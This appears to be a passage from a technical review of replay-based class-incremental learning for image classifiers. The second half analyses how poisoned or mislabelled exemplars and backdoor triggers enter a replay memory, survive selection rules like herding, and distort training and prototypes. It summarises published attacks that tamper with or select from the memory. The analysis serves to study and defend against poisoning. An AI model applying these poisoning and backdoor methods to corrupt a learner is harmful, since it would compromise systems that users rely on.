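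It isn't clear that distillation helps a learner that already has exemplars. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it helped iCaRL with ten classes per batch. In the tests by Masana and colleagues, adding distillation to plain replay with herded exemplars lowered final accuracy from 36.5% to 30.9%. Belouadah and colleagues got better overall results from iCaRL without distillation than with it, although the two versions came from different code. In their tests without memory, distillation reached 79.5% top-5 accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training. Distillation therefore seems to be more a substitute for exemplars than a necessary addition to them.

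### A few old images against many new ones

Replay reduces the bias towards recent classes but does not remove it. In iCaRL's tenth task on CIFAR-100, each new class has about 23 times as many training images as each old one. A network trained with cross-entropy learns these proportions along with everything else. Let $f_y(x)$ be how common an image like $x$ is within class $y$, and $n_y$ the number of training images of that class. The probabilities that minimise the expected loss are

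$$p_y(x)=\frac{n_y f_y(x)}{\sum_k n_k f_k(x)}.$$

If an image looks equally like a cat and a cow, the network should therefore give "cow" about 23 times the probability of "cat". That would be right if cows were 23 times as common, but the test set has as many cats as cows.

Given this formula, a possible remedy is to divide each probability by $n_y$ after training. Belouadah and colleagues applied this to plain replay and got the best overall score of all the methods they tested across 20 combinations of dataset, memory size and number of batches, though it was not the best in every combination.

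Weight alignment, or WA, corrects the output weights instead. Masana and colleagues describe earlier work showing that the weight vectors $w_y$ of new classes tend to be longer than those of old classes, which inflates their scores. WA first trains the network on new images and exemplars, with distillation. It then computes

$$\gamma=\frac{\text{average length of } w_y \text{ over old classes}}{\text{average length of } w_y \text{ over new classes}}$$

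and multiplies every new class's weight vector by $\gamma$. If the old vectors have an average length of 2 and the new ones an average length of 4, then $\gamma=0.5$ and the scores of new classes are halved. A cat that scored 3 for "cat" and 4 for "cow" now scores 3 and 2, so the network gets it right. The order of the new classes among themselves stays the same. The correction has a cost, though: a cow that scored 5 for "cow" and 3 for "cat" now comes out as a cat.

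BiC corrects the scores of the newest task by stretching and shifting them, using two numbers it fits to a few held-back images. This needs enough images to work. When Belouadah and colleagues gave BiC 250 exemplars for all of CIFAR-100, its top-5 accuracy was 50.5% with 20 batches and 19.6% with 50. End-to-End Incremental Learning instead finishes each task with a short round of training on equal numbers of images from every class. Masana and colleagues compared these methods on five tasks of 20 classes with 2,000 exemplars. Plain replay reached 40.9%, iCaRL 43.5%, BiC 45.7% and End-to-End Incremental Learning 47.6%. BiC seemed to have overcorrected for recency bias, while End-to-End Incremental Learning was the most accurate even though it still had some of that bias.

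### Learning the exemplars by heart

A small memory is also easy to overfit. At iCaRL's 70 passes per batch, an exemplar kept from the first of ten tasks to the end is replayed 630 times after its own task ends. With only about 20 images per class, the network can fit each one, perhaps by its background, without getting better at recognising other images of the class. Once it classifies them all correctly, the loss on them is close to zero, so further training on them changes the network little.

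Some results suggest that a tiny memory can be worse than none. Masana and colleagues froze the feature extractor after the first of ten tasks and trained only the output weights. Final accuracy was 14.4% when they also froze the output weights of old classes, and 11.3% when they retrained those weights with 2,000 exemplars. They also found that, with fewer than five exemplars per class, three replay methods did worse than a learner that had no memory and stopped changing its old output weights. Both overfitting and the imbalance between old and new images could be responsible, and these tests don't separate them.

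The overfitting shows more directly in language models. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) taught new facts to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, while replaying ordinary text. Repeating a fixed set of replay text 24 times made the model memorise it and raised perplexity on test text, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, from 24.6 to 172. Drawing fresh text for every pass prevented this. Cutting replay from 30% to 10% of the training data also helped, raising the proportion of new facts the model could recall from 17.4% to 25.1% and slightly improving perplexity. But the replay text came from the same domain as the test text, and the model still got worse on other kinds of text. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) trained a Llama 3.2 model on eight kinds of instructions in turn, combining replay with periodic weight resets and weight averaging. With more than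 20% of the old data in memory, this did better than methods that merge separately trained models.

### More images or more network

Cho and colleagues measured how much a larger memory helps on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with a ResNet-32. The table gives the percentage accuracy after the last task, averaged over five runs, for different numbers of exemplars kept from each class's 500 training images.

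| Method | 20 | 80 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.63 | 63.78 | 71.60 | 75.71 |
| iCaRL | 49.95 | 64.81 | 72.69 | 75.49 |
| BiC | 53.65 | 64.74 | 69.15 | 72.50 |
| WA | 61.32 | 66.19 | 71.42 | 73.83 |
| MEMO | 61.99 | 70.58 | 73.71 | 75.59 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 63.95 | 70.13 | 74.64 | 75.60 |
| FOSTER | 66.22 | 67.67 | 73.53 | 77.28 |

Going from 20 to 80 exemplars per class adds 15 points to plain replay, and going from 200 to 400 adds four. WA's lead over plain replay shrinks from 12.7 points to nothing as the memory grows. This is expected, because WA is designed for imbalanced data and hardly any imbalance remains with 400 exemplars per class. The choice of method therefore matters a great deal with the usual 20 exemplars but fairly little with 200.

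How much memory a learner needs also depends on the images. When Belouadah and colleagues cut the memory from 2% of the training data to 0.5%, BiC lost 5.8 points of top-5 accuracy on ImageNet but only 1.6 on faces and 1.3 on landmarks. Whether the memory has a fixed total size or a fixed number of exemplars per class seems to matter less. *S2IL* (2025) compared 2,000 exemplars in total with 20 per class. The fixed total, which gives early classes more exemplars at first, was never more than about 0.6 points ahead.

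The last three methods in the table keep exemplars but also use storage to expand the network. When a new task arrives, Dynamically Expandable Representation freezes its existing feature extractors, adds a new one, and classifies using the features from all of them. MEMO uses less storage by sharing the early layers and adding new copies of only the later ones. FOSTER adds one extractor to correct the old network's mistakes, then distils the two into a single network, so it needs the extra space only during training.

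Comparing these methods at equal numbers of exemplars is therefore unfair to plain replay. *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, the paper that introduced MEMO, gets its title from the size of a ResNet-32, whose roughly 463,500 four-byte weights take up as much space as 603 CIFAR images. The paper's iCaRL variant has 7,431 exemplars because they fill the same space as 2,000 exemplars and nine extra networks.

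By this count, Dynamically Expandable Representation with 20 exemplars per class uses as much storage as plain replay with about 74. At 80 exemplars per class, the nearest figure in the table, plain replay scores 63.78% and WA 66.19%, against 63.95% for the expanding network. This removes most of the expanding network's apparent 15-point advantage over plain replay.

When images are larger, a stored network takes up the space of fewer exemplars. A ResNet-18, the usual network for ImageNet, takes up the space of only about 300 photographs. In Cho and colleagues' tests on 100 ImageNet classes, Dynamically Expandable Representation reached 71.96% with 20 exemplars per class, and the space used by its nine extra networks would hold only about 28 more per class. Plain replay scored 50.52% with 20 exemplars per class and needed 200 to reach 73.79%, so it would very probably score lower than Dynamically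 Expandable Representation at equal storage. This fits the view in *No Forgetting Learning* that a bigger buffer can't make up for the advantages of a growing network, at least for photographs.

Saving computation may matter more than saving storage, however. Cho and colleagues point out that keeping a terabyte in the cloud costs less than $25 a month, while a machine with eight A100 GPUs can cost over $30 an hour. Training time grows with the size of both the memory and the network, and FOSTER took four to five times as long to train as plain replay.

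A large memory also makes it harder to learn new classes. In the same tests, accuracy on the newest task generally fell as the memory grew, because old data dominated the training. With 400 exemplars per class, training a fresh network on the stored and new images worked better than replay, reaching 78.94% against 75.71%. With 20 per class, the fresh network reached 46.15%, slightly below replay.

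### Starting from a pretrained network

Even in 2020, some learners did fairly well without storing any past examples. In the tests by Belouadah and colleagues, the best exemplar-free method overall was DeeSIL, which freezes its feature extractor after the first batch and trains simple linear classifiers on top. It reached 73.9% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with ten batches, against 79.7% for BiC with 5,000 exemplars and 85.5% with 20,000. A frozen extractor is limited by what it learned before freezing, so the natural next step was to start from one already trained on a very large image collection.

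Wang, Zhou and Ye (2025), in *Integrating Task-Specific and Universal Adapters for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning*, compared such learners with replay. All of them started from the same vision transformer, a large image network pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Their method, TUNA, freezes this network and trains a small add-on module, called an adapter, for each task. It also merges the adapters into one that serves all tasks. For each test image, it picks the adapter that gives the most confident prediction and adds that adapter's scores to those of the merged one. SimpleCIL doesn't train the network and classifies with the average features of each class. The table gives percentage accuracy after the last task. ImageNet-R contains drawings, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

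| Method | Exemplars per class | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 20 | 60.67 | 73.87 |
| MEMO | 20 | 66.62 | 75.79 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 20 | 74.32 | 77.93 |
| FOSTER | 20 | 74.48 | 84.91 |
| TagFex | 20 | 78.45 | 89.26 |
| SimpleCIL | 0 | 54.55 | 81.26 |
| TUNA | 0 | 80.95 | 92.15 |

On CIFAR-100, SimpleCIL beats three of the five replay methods without any training. Its result comes from a test with smaller batches, but its final averages don't depend on the batches. In those three cases, retraining a good network with 20 exemplars per class apparently hurt more than it helped. On ImageNet-R, where the pretrained features fit less well, SimpleCIL comes last.

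TUNA beats every replay method on both datasets, but the size of its lead on ImageNet-R is uncertain. Another table in the same paper lists TUNA at 79.42% on what appears to be the same test. That would cut its lead over TagFex, a replay method that adds features for each task, from 2.5 points to 1. Of the ten other exemplar-free methods in that second table, only one beat TagFex. So the best exemplar-free methods match or beat replay with 20 exemplars per class, but a typical one does not beat the best replay method.

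*Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) reports a similar advantage on CIFAR-100, with an average accuracy of 94.25% over the sequence against 89.87% for FOSTER. The FOSTER figure is identical to the one Wang and colleagues give, so it is probably not a new measurement. The method also keeps exemplars, about 18 per class, but it never trains on them and uses them only to adjust its classifier when the features move.

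An "exemplar-free" learner can still keep information from old data. TUNA stores the mean and variance of each class's features and replays these statistics to stop its classifier from forgetting. Statistics computed from poisoned images would carry some trace of them. Exemplar-free learners can also be large. *Miles* (2026) reports that its own method uses about 373 MB of memory and the smallest method it compared uses 348 MB, not counting exemplars. By comparison, 2,000 CIFAR images at their original size take up 6 MB and a ResNet-32 takes up 2 MB. If a device can't hold a large pretrained network, replay with a small network may be the only one of the two approaches it can use.

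These comparisons also leave out some of replay's better settings. None of them gives a replay method more than 20 exemplars per class, the point at which plain replay gained most from extra memory in Cho and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues use the same pretrained network across methods but don't equalize computing time, and they acknowledge that TUNA is slower at test time because each image passes through the network several times.

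The advantage also depends on pretraining. *DRDN* notes that methods that adapt a frozen transformer with learned prompts get much worse without it. *CI-CBM* (2026) makes the same point about methods built on pretrained transformers in general, and cites evidence that their accuracy tends to drop when pretraining uses only the first task's data. A hospital with an unusual kind of scan may be in roughly that position. If it also can't keep old scans, neither replay nor these methods will work as well for it as the benchmark figures suggest.

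## How poisoned examples enter the memory and stay there

An attacker who supplies poisoned images doesn't choose which of them the learner keeps. How many it keeps, if any, depends on what the attacker controls, how much of the class is poisoned and how the learner picks its exemplars.

### What the attacker controls

The weakest assumption is that the attacker can only supply some of the incoming images. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker controls the data of one task but has no knowledge of the other tasks and no access to the model. The attacker corrupts the images, for example by blurring them, and leaves the labels correct. They point out that one supplier rarely provides much of an ordinary training set but may well provide most of a small task.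 If every image of a class is poisoned, every exemplar of that class will be poisoned too, whatever the selection rule. Their experiments don't test this because their learners keep no exemplars.

An attacker who can also change labels can put pictures of one class on another class's list. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, the attacker adds a small checkerboard to 5% of a task's images and labels those images as the task's first class. The trigger can also be too faint for a person to see, as in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (2022). An attacker who can change only the labels can label cows as "horse", which may lower accuracy, but can't plant an artificial trigger, because that requires changing the images.

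iCaRL restricts all these attackers in one respect. It draws up each class's list only once, when the class arrives, so someone who supplies cows and horses can't add anything to the list for cats.

An attacker who can write to the stored files avoids that restriction and can put any image on any list, including in first place, where it lasts longest. This is a much stronger assumption, because the attacker has to break into the learner's storage. Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, simulated random errors of a similar kind by giving some samples a wrong label as they entered the buffer. Every such error is in the memory from the start, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a selection rule would have let it in.

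An attacker who controls the selection code can keep every poisoned image that arrives, and one who controls the training code can change what the network learns even from clean images. An attacker who can edit the model's weights can plant a backdoor directly, without any poisoned exemplars. An attacker who can only read the weights can compute an image's features and use them to estimate how likely herding is to choose that image.

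The claim that a memory carries poison forward is most interesting when the attacker controls only incoming data. An attacker with write access to the memory files can insert poison directly, and one who controls the training code or the weights doesn't need the memory.

Many published attacks assume the attacker has more access than a data supplier would. Pawlak and colleagues compared six earlier attacks and found that four needed data from several tasks and four needed access to the trained model. They call their own attack the first on class-incremental learners to need only one task's data and no model access. However, *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* had already made the same assumptions in its class-incremental tests in 2023. A backdoor attacker must also be able to add the trigger to the finished classifier's inputs.

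An attacker may not need the learner's own data to design poisoned images. In *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?*, Perla, Hossain and colleagues (2025) targeted the exemplar sets of learners trained on CIFAR-100. They made the poisoned images with stand-in networks trained on ImageNet photographs, and assumed that the attacker can see only the class the learner predicts.

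Reading the memory is a separate danger from writing to it. Anyone who copies the files gets the original pictures, which could be medical scans, and the trained network's outputs can also reveal which pictures are stored. Bonicelli and colleagues tested this with what they call a buffer guessing game. Given all the images from the first task of a replay learner trained on CIFAR-100, they tried to tell which were in its buffer. For each image, they measured how strongly the network's output still favored the right class after small random changes. Stored images were easier to pick out when the buffer was smaller, which they attribute to more repeated training on each image. The game requires a set of candidate pictures, so it can reveal that the learner kept a known scan but can't reconstruct an unknown one.

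### Random selection with 25 poisoned images

Suppose 25 of the 500 CIFAR-100 images labelled as one class are poisoned, and the memory holds $K=2{,}000$ images. If $m$ of these images come from that class, random selection keeps $25m/500$ poisoned images on average. After a first task of ten classes, $m=200$, so the memory contains an average of 10 poisoned images. After all 100 classes, $m=20$, and the average falls to one.

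An average of one leaves a good chance of none. The probability that the list contains no poisoned image is

$$\frac{\binom{475}{m}}{\binom{500}{m}},$$

which is the number of ways to choose $m$ images from the 475 clean ones, divided by the number of ways to choose $m$ from all 500. For $m=20$ this is about 35%. A learner that trained on 25 poisoned images would thus end up with a clean list about a third of the time, purely by luck. Trimming doesn't change the calculation, because the first 20 images of a randomly ordered list are themselves a random sample.

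Reservoir sampling gives nearly the same result. Once the learner has seen all 50,000 training images, each has a 4% chance of being in the memory. On average, one of the 25 poisoned images therefore remains, and the chance that none does is about 36%.

These figures depend on the share of poison within the class, which can be much higher than the share within the task. Suppose an attacker follows the method of *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* on a CIFAR-100 task with ten classes. The attacker poisons 5% of the task's 5,000 images, or 250, and gives them all the label of the first class. That class has only about 500 clean images, so about a third of the images with its label are poisoned. Random selection would then keep nearly 70 poisoned images at $m=200$ and about 7 at $m=20$. The chance of keeping none at $m=20$ is below one in 3,000. A "5% poisoning rate" can therefore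 lead to about one poisoned exemplar in the class's 20 if the rate is measured within the class, or about seven if it is measured within the task and all the poison has the same label.

### Why herding does not filter out poison

Herding tries to choose exemplars whose average matches the class average. That average includes every image with the class's label, even poisoned ones, so a representative list may need to include some poisoned images.

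An idealised example shows how this works. Each image has a single feature. It is 0 for the 95% of images that are clean and 1 for the 5% that are poisoned, so the class mean is 0.05. Suppose herding is filling place $k$ and has chosen $b$ poisoned images so far. Adding a clean image would make the list's average $b/k$, and adding a poisoned one would make it $(b+1)/k$. The second average is closer to 0.05 if the midpoint between the two is below 0.05:

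$$\frac{2b+1}{2k}<0.05,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k>10(2b+1).$$

The poisoned images therefore fill places 11, 31, 51, and so on. At place 10, a clean image and a poisoned one are equally good choices, and the example assumes that ties go to the clean image. If ties went to the poisoned image, each poisoned image would come one place earlier.

The table shows how many of the 25 poisoned images herding keeps in this example, compared with random selection and a rule that keeps the images closest to the class mean. Each class would have ten places if the memory held only 1,000 images or if there were 200 classes.

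| Places for the class | Random, on average | Random, chance of none | Herding | Closest to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | under 0.001% | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.3% | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 7% | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 35% | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

In this example, herding in effect selects as many poisoned images as random selection would on average, rounded to a whole number. It keeps them all out only when the list is short enough for that average to be at most one half. If 1% of the class were poisoned, the first poisoned image would be the 51st selected, so a list of 20 would contain none.

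The size of the difference between poisoned and clean features does not affect which images herding chooses in this example. If the poisoned images' feature were 100 instead of 1, every distance in the calculation would be 100 times as large, and herding would make the same choices. The closeness rule, which keeps the images nearest the mean, keeps no poison because every clean image is 0.05 from the mean and every poisoned one is 0.95 away. Mistaking herding for this rule would make iCaRL seem much safer than it is in this example.

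Real features have many dimensions, and iCaRL scales them to length 1. More importantly, clean images differ from each other, which can change the result completely. Suppose 20 of the clean images had a feature of 0.05 instead of 0. The class mean would barely move, and herding would choose those 20 images first, so a list of 20 would contain no poisoned images. If the clean images were instead split about evenly between $-1$ and 1, with the poisoned ones at 0, the mean would be almost exactly 0. Herding would then choose all 25 poisoned images first, so a list of 20 would contain only poisoned images, and the closeness rule would do just as badly.

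Which of these cases is realistic depends on where the network places poisoned images in feature space. Herding takes place after training on the new task, so the network has already learned to give those images the attacker's label. That could pull their features towards those of the clean images in the class, but there is some evidence that they can stay apart. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* reports a test on handwritten digits in which a clustering program split the target class into two groups by their features, and one group contained almost all the poisoned images. The learner in that test used generative replay and the digits are simple images, so the result may not carry over to iCaRL on photographs.

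### What selection rules keep when labels are wrong

Research on mislabelled data gives some idea of how much a selection rule can matter. Bang, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*, gave each image the score

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{loss}+\alpha\times\text{similarity},$$

where the similarity is to the stored images with the same label. A high loss suggests a wrong label, and a high similarity suggests that the image adds little variety. Whenever a new image arrives, the learner adds it to the memory and then drops the image with the highest score. Raising $\alpha$ therefore gives more weight to variety and less to getting the labels right.

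In a test on CIFAR-10 with a 500-image memory and 20% of the incoming labels wrong, more than 95% of the stored labels were correct for values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5. At $\alpha=0.6$, fewer than half were correct. Mislabelled images tend to look unlike the others with the same label, so a rule that selects for variety is likely to store them.

Selecting typical images has the opposite effect. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, kept images whose features resembled those of many others with the same label. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels wrong, this kept out 75.5% of the errors, compared with 36% for a filter based on how the network's training progressed. If those percentages are relative to the original error rate, about 5% of the stored labels were still wrong. With 60% of labels wrong, the method kept out only 54.3% of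 the errors, probably because correctly labelled images no longer stand out as clearly.

Selection rules that don't try to avoid errors seem to differ less. *May the Forgetting Be with You* (2024) cites studies of online learners in which existing rules brought no meaningful gain on mislabelled data. In Bang and colleagues' tests with 20% wrong labels, final accuracy was 54.5% with reservoir sampling, 54.8% with a rule that balances the classes, and 57.1% with one that seeks images of varied difficulty. These accuracies don't directly show how many mislabelled examples each rule stored.

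The figures for wrong labels may not apply to backdoors. A cow mislabelled "horse" has nothing in common with horses that would make the label easy to learn, so its loss tends to stay high for a while. A trigger is the same in every poisoned image, and *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* argues that networks learn it almost immediately. A triggered image could then have a low loss, and a rule that selects low-loss examples might let it into the memory. The main tests by Bang and colleagues also added no new classes during learning, so the results don't show how long an error lasts when each class has to keep giving up places to new ones.

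### How long a stored image lasts

iCaRL trims its lists from the end, so the poisoned image in place 11 of the herding example stays through all ten tasks of CIFAR-100. iCaRL removes the one in place 31 after the seventh task, when each class has 28 places, and the one in place 51 after the fourth.

This gives an advantage to an attacker who acts early. Suppose each poisoned image in the memory counts as one round of replay per later task. With random selection, 25 poisoned images in a class from the first task then produce about 28 rounds on average, ten of them in the second task, while 25 in a class from the ninth task produce about one. Poisoned images that enter the memory in the last task have no later task to influence, but they do help form iCaRL's prototypes.

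With reservoir sampling, a stored image has a one-in-two chance of surviving each time the number of images seen doubles, whatever its position. Subedi's method repeats herding for every class after each task, so a poisoned image can lose its place and later regain it, as long as it remains in the larger pool of stored images.

### More tasks, more chances to poison one

A learner that collects data many times gives attackers many opportunities. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* models this by assuming that an attacker succeeds in poisoning each of $n$ tasks with probability $p$, independently of the others. All the tasks stay clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the probability that at least one is poisoned is

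$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p=0.3$ and $n=10$, the paper gives a 97.17% chance that at least one task is poisoned, compared with 30% for a model trained only once. On average, three of the ten tasks are poisoned.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. If one supplier provides all ten batches and is either honest throughout or dishonest throughout, the chance that at least one is poisoned is still 30%. Suppose instead that an attacker has a 50% chance of being active for all ten tasks and, if active, poisons each task with 60% probability. Each task still has a 30% chance of being poisoned, but the chance that at least one is poisoned is about 50%. Suppliers who don't know each other fit the assumption better, but a shared labelling company or website could still expose several tasks to the same attacker.

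The comparison with ordinary training also assumes that a model trained once has only one chance to be poisoned. A model trained once on data from the same ten suppliers would have the same 97% chance of receiving some poison, although the poison would make up a smaller share of its training data. The extra risk comes from the number of independent sources, which often but not always increases with the number of tasks.

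The value of $p$ is an assumption too. With a 1% chance per task, the total over ten tasks is only 9.6%.

For a replay memory, the chance that some poison is still stored at the end matters more. This chance is $1-(1-pq)^n$, where $q$ is the probability that a poisoned task leaves at least one poisoned exemplar in the final memory. If each poisoned task contains one class with 25 poisoned images out of 500, and 20 of the 500 are kept at random in the final memory, then $q\approx0.65$ and the 97% falls to about 89%. With the closeness rule in the idealised example, $q=0$, so the final memory would be clean however many tasks the attacker had poisoned.

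## How a stored poisoned example changes the classifier

A poisoned example in the memory can affect the classifier's predictions in three ways. Plain replay trains the network on the example's stored label. Distillation trains the network to reproduce the scores its earlier version gave the example. iCaRL also averages the example's features into a class prototype. The same poisoned image can have a large effect through one of these mechanisms and none through another.

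### Training on a wrong label

Suppose the memory holds a picture of a cat labelled "dog", and the network gives it probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for cow. Under cross-entropy, replaying the picture pushes the dog score up with a strength of $1-p_{\text{dog}}=0.8$. It pushes the cat and cow scores down with strengths equal to their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.1.

The push spreads to other images. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the step adds $\eta(1-p_{\text{dog}})\varphi(x)$ to the output weights for "dog". With the features held fixed, the dog score of any other image $x'$ then rises by

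$$\eta\,(1-p_{\text{dog}})\,\varphi(x)^\top\varphi(x').$$

The increase is largest for images with similar features, which mostly means other cats.

Correctly labelled examples counteract a poisoned one. Suppose the memory holds 20 correctly labelled cats and one cat labelled "dog". If the network can't distinguish the mislabelled cat from the others, the loss is smallest when it gives every cat a probability of 1/21, or about 5%, for "dog", so it still classifies them all as cats. If it can distinguish the mislabelled cat, it can memorize that image without changing its predictions for the others. In both cases a single wrong label should change few predictions. Wrong labels are more dangerous when they outnumber the right ones among similar images, or when the poisoned images share a mark that the attacker can add to later inputs, as in a backdoor.

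An exemplar that iCaRL keeps through all ten CIFAR-100 tasks is presented 630 more times, but each presentation changes the classifier less because $1-p_{\text{dog}}$ approaches zero as the network learns the wrong label. In the tenth task, the picture is also only one of about 7,000 images in each pass.

Repetition matters more when the network begins to forget the wrong label. Suppose a later task changes the features, and the stored picture's probability of "dog" falls from 0.99 to 0.6. The push toward "dog" then rises from 0.01 to 0.4, and replay teaches the wrong label again. If the learner had discarded the picture, nothing in its training data would reteach that label.

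### Copying the earlier network's answer

iCaRL's training makes much less use of the stored label, which serves only to rule out the new classes. In the loss that Rebuffi and colleagues use, moving a stored cat picture from the cat list to the dog list wouldn't change a single training target.

In iCaRL, a wrong label sets the network's training targets during the task in which the image arrives. Later updates use distillation, which tries to preserve what the network has already learned from the poison, and this may be less than the attacker intended. If the network scores a mislabelled cat 0.9 for dog after the first of these tasks, the next update tries to keep that score at 0.9. If correctly labelled cats have held the score down to 0.1, the next update tries to keep it at 0.1, and the wrong label has no further effect on the network.

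Distillation can also pass on the old network's errors without a poisoned exemplar. iCaRL applies distillation to new images too, so if the old network has learned something false about cats and dogs, training on clean pictures of cows may pass part of it to the new network.

Dark Experience Replay never updates its stored scores, so a bad set of scores remains the target for as long as the image stays in memory. In iCaRL the targets change, so a mistake can fade or grow over several tasks.

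### Moving a prototype

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of a class's exemplars is poisoned. Let $\mu_c$ be the average feature vector of the clean exemplars and $\mu_p$ that of the poisoned ones. Before iCaRL rescales it to length 1, the class's prototype is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\mu_c+\varepsilon\mu_p=\mu_c+\varepsilon(\mu_p-\mu_c).$$

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the exemplars is poisoned, the prototype moves by $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the average of the clean exemplars and the average of the poisoned ones. One poisoned exemplar among 200 moves it by 0.5% of that distance, and one among 20 moves it by 5%.

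The average shift doesn't grow as the list shrinks, however, because random selection leaves the expected share of bad images the same.

A one-dimensional example shows how such a shift affects predictions. Suppose the cat prototype is at 0 and the dog prototype is at 10, so the boundary between them is at 5. If one of the 20 cat exemplars is really a dog with a feature value of 10, the cat prototype moves to 0.5 and the boundary to 5.25. Only images with feature values between 5 and 5.25 are classified differently. If seven of the 20 are dogs, the cat prototype moves to 3.5 and the boundary to 6.75, which affects many more images.

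Scaling features to length 1 limits the damage, because two such vectors are never more than 2 apart. One exemplar among 20 can therefore move the average by at most 0.1. Rescaling the average to length 1 can enlarge this shift, roughly doubling a small sideways shift if the class is so varied that its average has a length of only 0.5.

The random choice of exemplars often shifts a prototype more than one poisoned exemplar does. With 20 exemplars, a poisoned one would have to lie more than four times as far from the class mean as a typical image to shift the prototype by as much as the usual sampling error. One poisoned image among 20 is therefore a minor problem for iCaRL unless it also affects training.

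Unlike the other routes, the prototype route needs no later training to change the classifier. Its direct effect ends when the learner drops the image, whereas changes in the network's weights can remain.

### Tampering with the whole memory

The clearest evidence that stored data can ruin a classifier comes from an attack that mislabels every stored record. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise ordinary internet traffic and seven kinds of attack traffic, in four tasks of two classes each. The network uses plain replay, with a memory of 1%, 5% or 10% of each class's training records. The attacker can write to the memory but has no access to the network. After each task, the attacker gives every stored record a wrong label, chosen at random from the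 other classes in the memory.

Final accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53% with the smallest memory and to 0.52% with the larger ones. The same network trained without a memory also scored 0.52%. The two classes in the last task make up 0.52% of the test records, so a classifier that recognised only those two would get exactly this score.

Ariffin and colleagues' figures suggest that the poisoned network did learn the newest classes, although they conclude that it could not and that it put almost everything into a single class. They report macro-F1, the average of a score for each class that combines how many of its records the network finds and how often the network is right when it names that class. The network without a memory, which did put nearly everything into the newest classes, had a macro-F1 of 0.001, while the poisoned one had 0.21. Because the poisoned network gave so few correct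 answers overall, its score fits a network that recognised the two newest classes well and mislabelled records from the older ones.

Training on the flipped labels would also have this effect. A record of an old class never appears in later training with its right label, so training would push the probability the network gives that label toward zero. This also explains why the size of the memory made no difference, since all the labels were wrong at every size.

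Only the stored labels differed between the clean and poisoned runs, so the experiment shows that the memory caused the damage. But it used one random seed and one set of traffic data, and few attackers could relabel an entire memory. The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when only 5% of the exemplars are mislabeled. In iCaRL, the same tampering would corrupt the prototypes but not the training targets, so restoring the labels should repair the classifier immediately.

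An attacker may not need to change the stored data. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) assumes an insider who controls only which exemplars the learner replays. The insider can't see the network's weights but can read labels and logged losses. The attack replays more images from the classes with the highest losses, which leaves less replay for the others, and favours the highest-loss images within each class.

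On CIFAR-100 with a memory of 500 images, the attack lowered the final accuracy of plain replay from 35.2% to 20.3%, averaged over five runs. The average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks rose by 15.3 percentage points, from 57.4 to 72.7, so most of the loss would have occurred without the attack.

Sharshar and colleagues report that the attack barely changed the mix of classes that the learner replayed. That is hard to reconcile with their default settings, in which the learner draws 50 images at a time. Once it knows 100 classes, every draw leaves out at least half of them, so no draw can closely match the mix in the memory. The change in replay that lowered accuracy may have been larger than they report.

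### Poisoned images from stand-in networks

Perla and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who has to rely on stand-in networks. They attacked six learners that keep exemplar memories, using CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. They tested all 20 combinations of five known methods of making adversarial examples and four kinds of stand-in network, once with stand-ins trained on related ImageNet classes and once with stand-ins trained on CIFAR-100 itself.

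Their forgetting score for $N$ tasks is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\text{initial accuracy}_i-\text{final accuracy}_i\right).$$

The other measure, transferability, is the percentage of altered images that the attacked learner misclassifies. The table gives both measures for one setting, which uses a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet as the stand-in and MI-FGSM as the method. MI-FGSM changes an image in small steps to raise the stand-in's loss. The last two columns give the forgetting scores averaged over the 20 settings.

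| Learner | Forgetting, one setting | Transferability, one setting | Average forgetting, ImageNet stand-ins | Average forgetting, CIFAR-100 stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 10.56 | 52.76 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| MEMO | 6.29 | 46.21 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 6.20 | 45.99 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| iCaRL | 3.08 | 51.97 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| FOSTER | 1.50 | 51.64 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| WA | −4.36 | 25.01 | −3.0 | −3.5 |

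The 10.56 points can't be attributed to the attack alone, because replay learners also forget when nobody attacks them. Subedi's iCaRL learner, trained on clean data, lost far more than the 3.08 points here, so the two studies are probably measuring different things. The supplement to the attack paper doesn't make clear whether "initial" means accuracy on a task just after training on it or the accuracy of a clean learner. Perla and colleagues' charts compare the final accuracy of clean and poisoned versions of each learner, and any claim about the attack's damage has to be based on that comparison.

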